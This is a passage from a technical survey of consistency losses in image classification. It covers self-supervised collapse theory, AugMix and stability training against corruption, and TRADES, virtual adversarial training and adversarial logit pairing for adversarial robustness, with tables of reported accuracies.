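The table shows that both BYOL and SimSiam need a predictor, but it isn't a fair comparison of their accuracy because the BYOL runs lasted 300 epochs and the SimSiam runs 100. Without a predictor, BYOL is essentially Mean Teacher without labels, and it collapses. Averaging is not strictly necessary if the predictor learns fast enough, but it seems to improve accuracy. When Chen and He trained both methods for 800 epochs, BYOL reached 74.3% and SimSiam 71.3%.

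### What the theory explains

Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, analysed these methods for linear networks. The main idea survives in one dimension. Let the encoder multiply its input by w and let the predictor multiply the result by p. The data have variance 1, and the random alterations add noise with variance 0.25. With a stop-gradient and no averaging or weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights), their equations become:

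rate of change of w = p w (1 − 1.25p)

rate of change of p = r w² (1 − 1.25p)

Here r is the predictor's learning rate relative to the encoder's. At p = 0.8, both p and w stop changing, whatever the value of w. The predictor's scaled-down prediction now compensates for the noise, so the encoder no longer shrinks.

Without a predictor, p is always 1. The rate for w is then −0.25w, so w falls to zero. Without a stop-gradient, the rate for w is −w[(p − 1)² + 0.25(p² + 1)]. The bracketed term is always positive, so w falls to zero even with a predictor.

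The predictor also has to adapt before w shrinks to zero. Suppose w starts at 0.5 and p at 1. With r = 1, w shrinks to zero while p is still about 0.87. With r = 10, p reaches 0.8 and w settles at about 0.46. This agrees with Grill and colleagues' finding that a faster-learning predictor can replace averaging.

The linear analysis fits the experiments well, but Tian and colleagues' detailed results depend on the strong assumptions that the data vary equally in all directions, that the predictor is symmetric and that the teacher's weights are always proportional to the student's. Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) dropped several of these assumptions in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* and proved that stop-gradient and averaging do not, in general, minimise the original loss or any other smooth function. If training converges, the result is generally not collapsed.

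That condition may not hold in practice. When Ponce and colleagues trained on real videos for 300,000 steps, neither procedure appeared to converge. Their proof that the useful solutions are stable covers only linear networks that start near one, and some of their simulations still ended in trivial solutions.

Other explanations are no more complete. Chen and He suggest that SimSiam alternates between fixing a representation for each image and training the network to match it. In support, they replaced the predictor with a running average of each image's outputs and still obtained 55.0% accuracy. But they acknowledge that their hypothesis does not explain why collapse does not occur. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) attributes the absence of collapse to a part of the gradient that works against the outputs gathering around a common centre.

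Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, study why collapse begins. In their model, the class targets are trainable. Collapse does not occur if the model can classify every example consistently, but a small share of contradictory examples, such as mislabelled ones, causes a slow collapse after accuracy first improves. In a single 200-epoch run on handwritten digits, combining a stop-gradient with an extra linear layer prevented this, though Yao and colleagues warn that rare collapses remain possible.

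Collapse can also be partial. According to *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (2022), SimSiam loses accuracy in smaller networks because some features become constant or duplicate others. Chen and He's check, which measures how much each feature varies across images, would not detect duplicated features.

### Averaged teachers against robust overfitting

Zhang and colleagues, whose comparison of squared error and KL divergence appeared above, also added an averaged teacher to adversarial training in 2022. They hoped to reduce robust overfitting. Until epoch 100 of 200, when the learning rate first drops and robust overfitting sets in, the student trains on adversarial examples in the usual way. After that, the loss becomes

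L(f_θ(x′), y) + λ‖f_θ(x′) − f_φ(x)‖²

The student sees the adversarial example x′, and the teacher sees the clean image x. The attack tries to increase both terms of the loss. The teacher's weights are averaged with a decay of 0.999, and the developer keeps the teacher as the finished model after training. The table lists plain adversarial training first and the version with an averaged teacher second, with perturbations of at most 8/255.

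| Network and data | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy, best checkpoint | Gap between training and test robust accuracy, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 83.62% → 83.56% | 46.96% → 50.75% | 42.05 → 17.41 points |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 56.96% → 58.17% | 24.13% → 26.03% | 69.05 → 36.11 points |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 88.96% → 91.67% | 46.41% → 50.71% | 48.59 → 26.53 points |
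| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 86.84% → 84.52% | 51.56% → 53.46% | 50.82 → 21.16 points |

Robust accuracy rose by about two to four points, and only the larger network lost much clean accuracy. Overfitting is harder to judge because Zhang and colleagues tabulate robust accuracy for the best checkpoint but, for the last one, only the gap between training and test accuracy under attack. That gap can narrow because test accuracy holds up or because training accuracy falls. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 teacher's test accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.25% and its final gap was 17.41 points, so its final accuracy on attacked training images was at most 73.7%. Some of the narrowing may therefore reflect a looser fit to the training images.

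A smaller gap can also come with lower accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues applied the consistency loss from the first epoch, the gap shrank further, to 13.23 points, but clean accuracy fell to 79.46% and AutoAttack accuracy to 49.63%.

Averaging seems to matter less than the consistency loss. Without averaging, robust accuracy rose more slowly but ended at a similar level, and the gap was almost the same. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the consistency loss accounts for most of the reduction in overfitting and that averaging slightly improves robust accuracy. This fits the SVHN results, where Mean Teacher and the Π-model performed equally well when all labels were available.

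More recent work gives only indirect evidence about this method. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) still treats robust overfitting as a problem and finds it more severe at larger perturbation bounds than at 2/255.

The teacher's confidence may also matter. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports marked robust overfitting in students of overconfident robust teachers and very little in students of less confident ones, though the mechanism remains unclear. Those teachers were separate networks, but if this link also holds for averaged teachers, an overconfident student would be a problem because its teacher would gradually become overconfident too.

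## Consistency under augmentation and natural corruption

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into searching for perturbations that make the model fail. A developer who is mainly worried about noise, blur or file compression can draw perturbations at random instead. This takes much less computation and often preserves or improves accuracy on clean images. The main risk is that a random perturbation sometimes changes what the image shows.

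### Stability training

*Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) was motivated by the problem that a network can compute quite different features for a photograph and its compressed copy, which image search has to recognise as the same picture. Classifiers had similar trouble with video. One gave "fox" a score of 27% on one frame and 63% on the next, although the frames looked the same.

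Zheng and colleagues' method, stability training, adds Gaussian noise to every pixel of an image x to make x′. A consistency loss compares the outputs for x and x′, using cross-entropy as the distance for classification tasks. The classification loss applies only to the clean image, because training directly on noisy copies made the model worse at its original task. On a test of ranking images by similarity, training on copies with a noise standard deviation of 0.2 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) lowered the model's score from 7,312 to 5,065. With stability training, the score was 7,368.

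They also tested the method on ImageNet:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Stability training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 75.1% | 75.7% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 61.1% | 67.9% |

The network improved under heavy JPEG compression even though the training perturbations were random noise, which looks little like JPEG damage. The consistency training also took little compute, because the researchers trained the network normally and then used the consistency loss only to fine-tune the last layers. They found this worked as well as using the loss on the whole network from the start.

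However, their comparison with noisy training images covers only the ranking task, so the ImageNet figures do not separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the noise. In *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019) made this comparison on ImageNet data. They report that stability training matched data augmentation or beat it for specific transformations, and was more robust to distortions absent from training.

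### AugMix

Gaussian noise is a narrow kind of alteration. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, wanted more variety without making the images unrecognisable, which can easily happen when several operations follow one another. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw one to three operations at random, such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of colour levels, and apply them in sequence to the clean image. This is one chain.
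2. Make three such chains, each starting from the clean image.
3. Average the three results pixel by pixel, with random weights that sum to one.
4. Average that mixture with the clean image, again with a random weight.
5. Repeat the whole procedure to get a second altered image.

Suppose a pixel has the value 100 in the clean image and 120, 60 and 90 after the three chains. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mixture is 96. If the clean image then gets a weight of 0.4, the final value is 97.6. The mixing keeps the result fairly close to the original even when one chain has distorted the image heavily.

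The network processes all three views, the clean image and the two altered ones, and the loss is

L(p_clean, y) + λ JS(p_clean, p₁, p₂)

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, here between three outputs instead of two. Using only one altered view worked less well, and adding a third brought little.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which apply Hendrycks and Dietterich's 15 corruptions to the standard test images. They removed every augmentation operation that overlapped with these corruptions, including noise, blur, contrast and brightness. The table shows a WideResNet's error rates as they added the parts of the method.

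| Training | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| One random chain | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| One random chain, with consistency loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Mixed chains | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Mixed chains, with consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

The consistency loss helped in all four comparisons, by 1.9 to 3.9 points, but most of the improvement came from the altered images themselves.

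The ablation gives no clean error rates, so it does not show how the loss alone affects clean accuracy. With the complete method, the WideResNet's clean error on CIFAR-10 fell from 5.2% to 4.9%, although clean error rose slightly for one of the four networks tested. On ImageNet, clean error fell from 23.9% to 22.4%. The adversarially trained networks in the same study averaged 17.3% clean error on CIFAR-10, and their error on corrupted images was only slightly lower than that of standard networks (27.2% against 29.0%).

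### AugMix and corruption robustness in 2025 and 2026

AugMix is still in use. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) uses it as a comparison method, and *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) applies it, with its Jensen-Shannon loss, to medical images. This makes it a common reference point but gives little evidence of how much the loss adds in newer networks.

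Image corruption still greatly reduces accuracy, at least for small networks. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports a ResNet-18 with 69.2% accuracy on clean ImageNet images and 32.9% on corrupted ones. Over eight training runs, the paper's new method raised accuracy on corrupted images to between 34.2% and 37.6%, while clean accuracy fell to just over 68%.

Researchers have also used consistency after training to detect errors, because a prediction that changes under small perturbations is probably less trustworthy. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10-C with 14 models, using AUROC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of right from wrong predictions. Consistency scored 0.828, slightly below the model's own confidence at 0.835. It beat the margin, another confidence measure, by 0.05 to 0.11 on noise,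 but was about 0.04 worse on blur, where a wrong prediction can easily stay the same under perturbation.

### Why the loss can add something to labels

The AugMix consistency loss needs three views of every image, so the ablation leaves open whether a network trained with it benefits simply from seeing more views per step. Botev, Bauer and De (2022), in *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*, removed this difference by giving every network 16 augmented views of each CIFAR-100 image, or eight of each ImageNet image. They compared training with and without a penalty on the KL divergence between the views, and applied the label to the views in both cases.

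They also varied how the classification loss combined the views. Suppose a model gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.9 on one view and 0.3 on another. Averaging the two losses gives 0.65, whereas averaging the probabilities gives 0.6, for a loss of 0.51. A model that assigned 0.6 on both views would have a loss of 0.51 either way. Averaging the losses therefore already penalizes disagreement somewhat, unlike averaging the probabilities. The KL term penalizes disagreement directly, adding a penalty of 0.91 for the first model and zero for the second.

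| Clean accuracy | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | ImageNet, NF-ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| One view per image | 74.1% | 78.2% |
| Several views, losses averaged | 75.0% → 75.9% | 79.3% → 80.1% |
| Several views, probabilities averaged | 72.5% → 75.8% | 76.6% → 80.4% |
| Several views, logits averaged | 64.3% → 75.9% | 69.6% → 80.4% |

The arrows show the effect of adding the penalty. The penalty raised accuracy by 0.8 or 0.9 points over averaging the losses, the best ordinary method. With the penalty, all three methods reached nearly the same accuracy, which supports Botev and colleagues' view that the benefit comes from agreement between individual predictions. A penalty weight of 1 worked well, but very large weights reduced accuracy. The ImageNet results come from single runs, and the experiments measure clean accuracy, not accuracy under corruption.

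Yang and colleagues' theorem for linear regression, described earlier, offers the explanation that exact consistency leaves fewer coefficients to estimate. The theorem also assumes independent label noise of equal variance and enough variation in the inputs to determine a unique solution. It applies to error on the training inputs and their perturbed copies, not on new inputs.

Their proof for a finite consistency weight shows what happens in between. If the perturbation alters one variable independently of the others, and that variable has variance 1 and a true coefficient of θ, its expected contribution to the error on clean inputs is

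θ² · (s / (1 + s))² + (σ² / N) · 1 / (1 + s)²

Here s is the consistency weight multiplied by the strength of the perturbation. The first part is the error from shrinking a coefficient that should not shrink, and the second comes from the label noise. With 50 examples and a noise variance of 1, the values are:

| s | Irrelevant variable (θ = 0) | Relevant variable (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
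| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.255 |
| No limit (exact consistency) | 0 | 1 |

At s = 0.1, the benefit from two irrelevant variables outweighs the harm to one relevant variable. At s = 1, about 16 irrelevant variables are needed to offset that harm. A perturbation that occasionally affects a relevant variable can therefore still be useful, provided the weight is low.

Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a neural network trained on 10,000 CIFAR-100 images. With seven altered copies per image, training on labels gave 69.4% accuracy. The consistency loss gave 68.6% at a weight of 1, 70.6% at 5 and 68.7% at 20. Its advantage was largest with one copy per image, at 2.1 points, and fell to 1.0 with fifteen.

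### Augmentations that change the label

Turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it look like a 9. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of both digits, and the developer adds an upside-down copy of each image under its original label. Half of the images that look like a 9 now have the label 6. The best the model can do on these images is give each label a probability of 0.5, however much data it has.

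A consistency loss does less harm here because it leaves the copies unlabelled. Let a be the probability of the correct digit on clean images. With squared error between the probabilities, the loss per image is

−log a + 2λ(2a − 1)²

If gradients flow through both passes, the best value of a is about 0.60 at λ = 1 and 0.51 at λ = 10. The model still ranks the correct digit first, but with a large weight the margin is so small that a slight change could reverse the ranking.

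Photographs have less obvious versions of the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues show a bird whose species appears to change when an augmentation swaps its colours. Yang and colleagues tested what happens as alterations accumulate, by applying more random transformations to each image in sequence:

| Transformations | Labels | Consistency, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.56% | 70.66% |
| 2 | 69.32% | 70.65% |
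| 5 | 69.97% | 70.01% |
| 10 | 69.66% | 68.95% |

They believe that the consistency loss fell behind at ten transformations because it enforced agreement where the label had changed. This seems to conflict with their theory, which favours the consistency loss for such perturbations. But the theory lets the developer choose the best weight, and they kept it at 10 in these runs. A lower weight might have restored the advantage.

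One remedy is to make the label less certain as the transformation gets stronger. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) does this with functions based on human vision studies, another model's outputs or image similarity. As the title indicates, the approach helps less when training combines several augmentations.

### Class losses behind a good average

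Most ImageNet training uses random crops that can be as small as 8% of the image, which may leave out the object. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, drew attention to the classes that lose accuracy. In their most striking example, they pretrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and used it on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Adding random crops to the pretraining lowered accuracy on one class from 70% to 30%. They also found such losses with weight decay, although it contains no assumption about which changes to an image matter.

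*Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) measured the effect of crops on ImageNet. On average, accuracy was lower in 12.3% of classes than with a fixed central crop, and it fell by 22 points for cassette players.

Some of these accuracy losses are less serious than they look. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) measured them again using newer labels that allow several correct answers per image. For the 50 worst-affected classes, the average loss fell from about five points to one. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", for example, and stronger cropping mostly changes which of the two the model predicts. Under the newer labels, 37 classes still lost more than four points, compared with 83 under the original ones.

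Kirichenko and colleagues attribute many of the real losses in accuracy to overlap between classes. If a crop of a car shows only a wheel, the model learns to label it a car. It then labels photographs of wheels as cars, and accuracy on "wheel" falls. Likewise, a crop of an academic gown may show only the mortarboard.

Balestriero and colleagues tried switching off random crops for the classes that lost accuracy, but this failed because it left them on for other classes, such as cars. Kirichenko and colleagues instead used milder crops for the classes to which the model wrongly assigned the most images.

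| Training | All classes | 50 worst-affected classes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong crops (at least 8% of the image) | 76.79% | 53.93% |
| Mild crops (at least 60%) | 74.65% | 59.11% |
| No random crops for affected classes | 76.11% | 43.02% |
| Milder crops for 50 classes that attract errors | 76.68% | 56.34% |

The last method recovered almost half of the loss and reduced accuracy by only 0.1 points on average. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers appear to have chosen the classes and crop sizes on the same validation images they used to report accuracy. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) instead treats training as a two-player game and reports a smaller gap between the best and worst classes.

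These experiments concern augmentation with labels, but the car and wheel problem should carry over to consistency losses. Suppose a model gives "car" a probability of 0.9 for a clean photograph of a car and 0.3 for a crop of its wheel. Training with the label gives the crop's "car" logit a gradient of 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. A KL consistency loss with a weight of 1 and the clean output as a constant target gives 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, so it pushes the wheel towards "car" almost as hard. If gradients also flow through the clean output, the loss pulls the prediction for the whole car towards "wheel" as well.

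The size of the effect is untested. The main results for AugMix, Botev and colleagues' penalty, and Yang and colleagues' loss are averages over all classes, which could hide drops in accuracy on individual classes. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing the errors class by class. The same check would work for a consistency loss if the second model were trained with a lower consistency weight.

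## Consistency under adversarial perturbation

AugMix and similar methods draw their perturbations at random, which does little to protect a network against perturbations that an attacker chooses. A consistency loss can instead use the perturbation that changes the output most. Finding this perturbation requires no label, because the search only compares the model's outputs on the clean and perturbed inputs.

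### Virtual adversarial training

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, used this idea to improve accuracy on clean images, especially when few of them have labels. Their consistency loss is

max over r of KL( p(x), p(x + r) ), where r has length at most ε

Here p(x) is the model's output for the clean input. Training treats this output as a constant and uses it in place of the label, hence "virtual". The perturbation is bounded in Euclidean (ℓ2) distance, so it can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

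An ordinary attack starts by following the gradient at the clean image. That fails here because the divergence is zero at r = 0 and cannot go lower, so its gradient there is zero too. Miyato and colleagues use the curvature instead. For a small r, the divergence is about ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, and the worst direction is the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. Computing H for a whole image would take too long, so they approximate the eigenvector:

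1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Move the image a tiny distance along d and compute the gradient of the divergence there. This gradient is roughly proportional to Hd.
3. Rescale the gradient to length 1 and use it as the new d. Repeat from step 2 if necessary.
4. Set r = εd.

Suppose a model has two inputs and two classes, its logit is 3x₁ + 4x₂, and it gives each class a probability of 0.5. Then H has the rows (2.25, 3) and (3, 4). One round starting from d = (1, 0) gives (2.25, 3), or (0.6, 0.8) after rescaling, which is exactly the worst direction. A perturbation of size ε = 0.1 in that direction gives a divergence of about 0.031. A perturbation in the direction (0.8, −0.6) does not change the output.

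In this example, a random direction would give about half the maximum divergence on average. If a model with 3,072 inputs were sensitive in only one direction, a random direction would give about 1/3,072 of the maximum on average. This is one reason random noise is a weak substitute for an attack.

One round was enough in practice, so training took at most about three times as much computation as usual. The table compares test error rates with those from a version of the loss that uses random directions. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits.

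| Data | No consistency loss | Random direction | Worst direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all labels | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR-10, all labels | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | – | 18.56% | 14.87% |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels | – | 8.41% | 6.83% |

Perturbing images in the worst direction helped more in every case, and the difference was largest when labels were scarce. However, these results are error rates on clean images, and a single approximate step is too weak an attack to train a network that withstands PGD.

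### TRADES

TRADES, the method of Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, aims directly at robust accuracy. An image counts against robust accuracy if the model misclassifies the clean version, or if it classifies the clean version correctly but some permitted perturbation changes the prediction. Therefore

robust error = clean error + boundary error

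In the invented example near the start, which uses 100 test images, the clean error is 15%, the boundary error is 35% and the robust error is 50%.

Like predicted labels, these percentages change in jumps, so training needs smooth substitutes. Cross-entropy replaces the clean error, as usual. For the boundary error, the derivation is easiest with two classes, where the model computes a score f(x) and predicts its sign, and the label y is +1 or −1:

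1. The boundary error counts images for which f(x) has the same sign as y but some f(x′) does not. For these images, f(x′) disagrees with y exactly when it disagrees with f(x), so the condition becomes f(x)f(x′) ≤ 0. The label is no longer needed to detect the change.
2. Count every image that meets this condition, including those the model misclassifies. The count can only increase, so it is an upper bound on the boundary error.
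3. Replace the count with a smooth function of f(x)f(x′) that is at least 1 whenever the product is zero or negative.

Step 2 has a drawback. In the example, the count rises from 35 to 42, so a model can lower this part of the loss by making seven wrong predictions stable.

With more than two classes, a divergence between the two sets of probabilities takes the place of the smooth function:

L(f(x), y) + λ · max over x′ of KL( f(x), f(x′) )

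Zhang and colleagues write the weight as 1/λ and use cross-entropy between the outputs, whereas later descriptions such as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) give KL divergence. The choice matters because TRADES lets gradients flow through both outputs, so cross-entropy would also reward the model for being more confident on clean images. The theory covers only binary classification, for which they prove that no tighter bound of this kind holds for every data distribution. They describe the extension to more classes as a heuristic.

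Each training step works as follows:

1. Start x′ at the clean image plus a tiny amount of random noise, since the gradient of the divergence is zero at the clean image itself.
2. Take ten PGD steps that increase the divergence between the outputs for x and x′.
3. Update the weights to lower the classification loss on the clean image plus λ times the divergence.

Unlike ordinary adversarial training, TRADES applies the label only to the clean image, so the perturbed image affects training only through the consistency loss. The table shows how accuracy changed as Zhang and colleagues raised the consistency weight for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They measured robust accuracy with a 20-step attack and a bound of 0.031, just below 8/255. The last column is the difference between clean and robust accuracy, which estimates the boundary error.

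| Consistency weight | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.8% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 51.9% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.3% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.0% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.2% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.1% |

On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18.2 points and reduced clean accuracy by 4.3 points. Raising it from 3 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 1.0 point and reduced clean accuracy by 2.1 points. On MNIST, with a perturbation bound of 0.1, increasing the weight over the same range raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, perhaps because the task is easier. Gradient conflict between the two terms may cause part of the drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

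A larger network with a weight of 6 reached 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network under the same kind of attack. Much of this advantage disappears in a more careful comparison. In *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Tack, Yu and colleagues trained the same WideResNet with TRADES and with plain adversarial training, kept the best checkpoint of each and tested them with AutoAttack. TRADES had 53.02% robust accuracy, compared with 51.24% for adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was 3.3 points lower. This broadly agrees with Rice and colleagues' finding that early stopping brings plain adversarial training level with TRADES.

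These scores are now out of date, since the best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison has 75.28% robust accuracy. TRADES is still a common reference point, and Teymourian and colleagues present its KL penalty as one of the basic forms of adversarial training. They also tested whether the KL divergence could warn of catastrophic overfitting during one-step training, but it reacted later than their own measure, which compares gradients from successive attack steps.

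### Adding unlabelled images

The network that Mądry and colleagues trained had a clean error of about 13% and a boundary error of about 41%. Most of its robust error therefore came from the part that a developer can reduce without labels. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, tested whether unlabelled images could do this, and tried two kinds of target:

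- **Online targets** come from the model's current output on the clean image, with a stop-gradient. The loss is the same as in virtual adversarial training, but the attack uses several PGD steps.
- **Fixed targets** come from a separate classifier, which the developer first trains in the ordinary way on the labelled images. It assigns a label to each unlabelled image, and adversarial training then uses these labels as if they were correct.

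Uesato and colleagues also combined the two losses. They used 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and treated up to 32,000 others as unlabelled. For SVHN, they used 1,000 labelled images, up to 60,000 unlabelled ones and a smaller perturbation bound.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | SVHN robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| With unlabelled images, both losses | 54.1% | 84.4% |
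| Same images, all with true labels | 55.5% | 86.2% |

By these figures, the unlabelled images gave 94% of the improvement in robust accuracy that true labels would have given on CIFAR-10, and 91% on SVHN. The paper reports almost 98% for both, but that seems to be the ratio of the accuracies rather than of the improvements.

Online targets alone raised CIFAR-10 robust accuracy by 12.9 points, 6.4 points better than virtual adversarial training. Fixed targets did considerably better than online ones on CIFAR-10 when there were many unlabelled images. One likely reason is that the fixed targets came from a classifier trained only on clean images, so they contained fewer mistakes. The two methods did about equally well on SVHN, and on CIFAR-10 when there were few unlabelled images. Combining them worked best.

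Errors in the fixed targets did surprisingly little harm to robust accuracy. Uesato and colleagues found that it stayed roughly level as the error rate of the classifier supplying the targets rose from 7% to 23%. Even when 48% of the targets were wrong, robust accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with labelled images alone. In ordinary training on such targets, clean accuracy fell by about 0.78 points for each additional point of error. They suggest that the unlabelled images mainly teach the model to keep its predictions stable, which does not require the predictions to be right.

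They then added images from a large web collection to the full CIFAR-10 training set, using an ordinary classifier to select the images most likely to belong to its ten classes. The table includes a stronger attack that targets several wrong classes.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | 20-step attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | WideResNet-34 | 84.92% | 57.11% | 52.58% |
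| With 200,000 web images | WideResNet-34 | 85.85% | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| With 500,000 web images | WideResNet-34 | 78.34% | 58.04% | 48.99% |
| With 200,000 web images | WideResNet-106 | 86.46% | 63.65% | 56.30% |

With the same network, 200,000 extra images raised robust accuracy by 5.1 points under the weaker attack but by only 0.8 points under the stronger one. Most of the 3.7-point improvement in the last row came with the deeper network. Every result was worse with 500,000 extra images than with 200,000, which Uesato and colleagues attribute to the larger share of images that belong to none of the ten classes.

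### Comparing two attacked views

Tack and colleagues combine adversarial perturbation with the random augmentation described in the previous section to reduce robust overfitting. For each training image, they make two random augmentations, attack each one separately using the true label, and add the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's outputs on the two attacked images to the usual adversarial training loss.

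Robust networks tend to be less confident than ordinary ones, so Tack and colleagues double the logits to make the predictions more confident before computing the divergence.

The proposed reason for training a model to produce similar outputs on two attacked versions of an image is that an attack reveals the wrong class to which the model gives the highest probability. Among successful attacks, 77% led to the wrong class that already had the highest probability on the clean image. The loss trains the model to keep this class the same regardless of how the image was cropped or recoloured.

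The choice of inputs made a clear difference. All four ResNet-18 networks in this comparison used the same augmentations, and the robust accuracies come from a 100-step attack:

| Consistency loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.41% | 55.18% |
| Between two clean augmentations | 88.01% | 53.11% |
| With only one of the two attacked | – | 53.20% |
| Between two attacked augmentations | 86.45% | 56.38% |

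Enforcing consistency between clean augmentations, which works well against natural corruption, raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by about two points. Enforcing it between attacked augmentations improved both, though by little more than a point. Most of the method's benefit came from stronger augmentation. Replacing the usual crops and flips with a more varied set of augmentations raised robust accuracy at the end of training from 44.86% to 55.18%, and adding the consistency loss raised it to 56.38%.

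The main results combine both changes, so they overstate the effect of the loss alone. The table lists AutoAttack accuracy first without the method, then with it.

| Network and base method | Last checkpoint | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 40.43% → 48.57% | 47.63% → 49.05% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 46.32% → 47.68% | 49.32% → 49.01% |
| WideResNet, adversarial training | 45.62% → 52.36% | 51.24% → 54.08% |
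| WideResNet, TRADES | 46.17% → 51.94% | 53.02% → 53.11% |

The method greatly reduces the decline late in training, but it helps much less when developers already stop training early. With TRADES and early stopping, it barely improves robust accuracy, and the better reason to use it is clean accuracy, which rose from 84.30% to 87.92% for the WideResNet at its best checkpoint.

Tack and colleagues' results also show that the choice of attack can reverse a ranking. They applied their loss to MART, another variant of adversarial training. Under the 100-step attack, the WideResNet trained with MART had 64.80% robust accuracy and the one trained with plain adversarial training had 60.99%. Under AutoAttack, the MART model had 53.33% and the plain adversarial training model had 54.08%.

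### Adversarial logit pairing

The best-known case of misleading robustness involves a consistency loss. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained networks on a mixture of labeled clean and adversarial images, and added a penalty on the squared distance between the logits for each clean image and its adversarial version. They reasoned that the model can learn from the labels only that both images belong to the same class, but can also learn from the penalty that they are versions of the same picture.

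The test of logit pairing used ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 16/255 and targeted attacks, in which the attacker tries to make the model predict a particular wrong class. Adversarial training alone gave 3.9% accuracy under attack. Adding logit pairing raised this to 27.9%, far above any earlier result.

Another of their findings should perhaps have raised doubts. Penalising the distance between logits for randomly paired clean images also seemed to make networks robust on MNIST and SVHN, although the two images in most pairs belonged to different classes. This penalty contains no information about perturbations and mainly encourages small logits. Logit squeezing, a variant that penalises logit size directly, worked even better on MNIST.

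Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Running the original attack for 100 steps instead of 20 reduced accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced its chosen class in 98.6% of cases. When any wrong class counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The test therefore shows that the released model was not robust, but leaves the 27.9% unverified.

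In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) examined more models, including another that Kannan and colleagues had released. They varied the attack's settings and restarted it from many random points. They limited perturbations to 16/255 for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Data and training | Accuracy, default attack | Accuracy, strongest attack tried |
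|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random clean pairs | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, clean and adversarial images | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10, the same with adversarial logit pairing | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, released logit pairing model | 31.8% | 3.6% |
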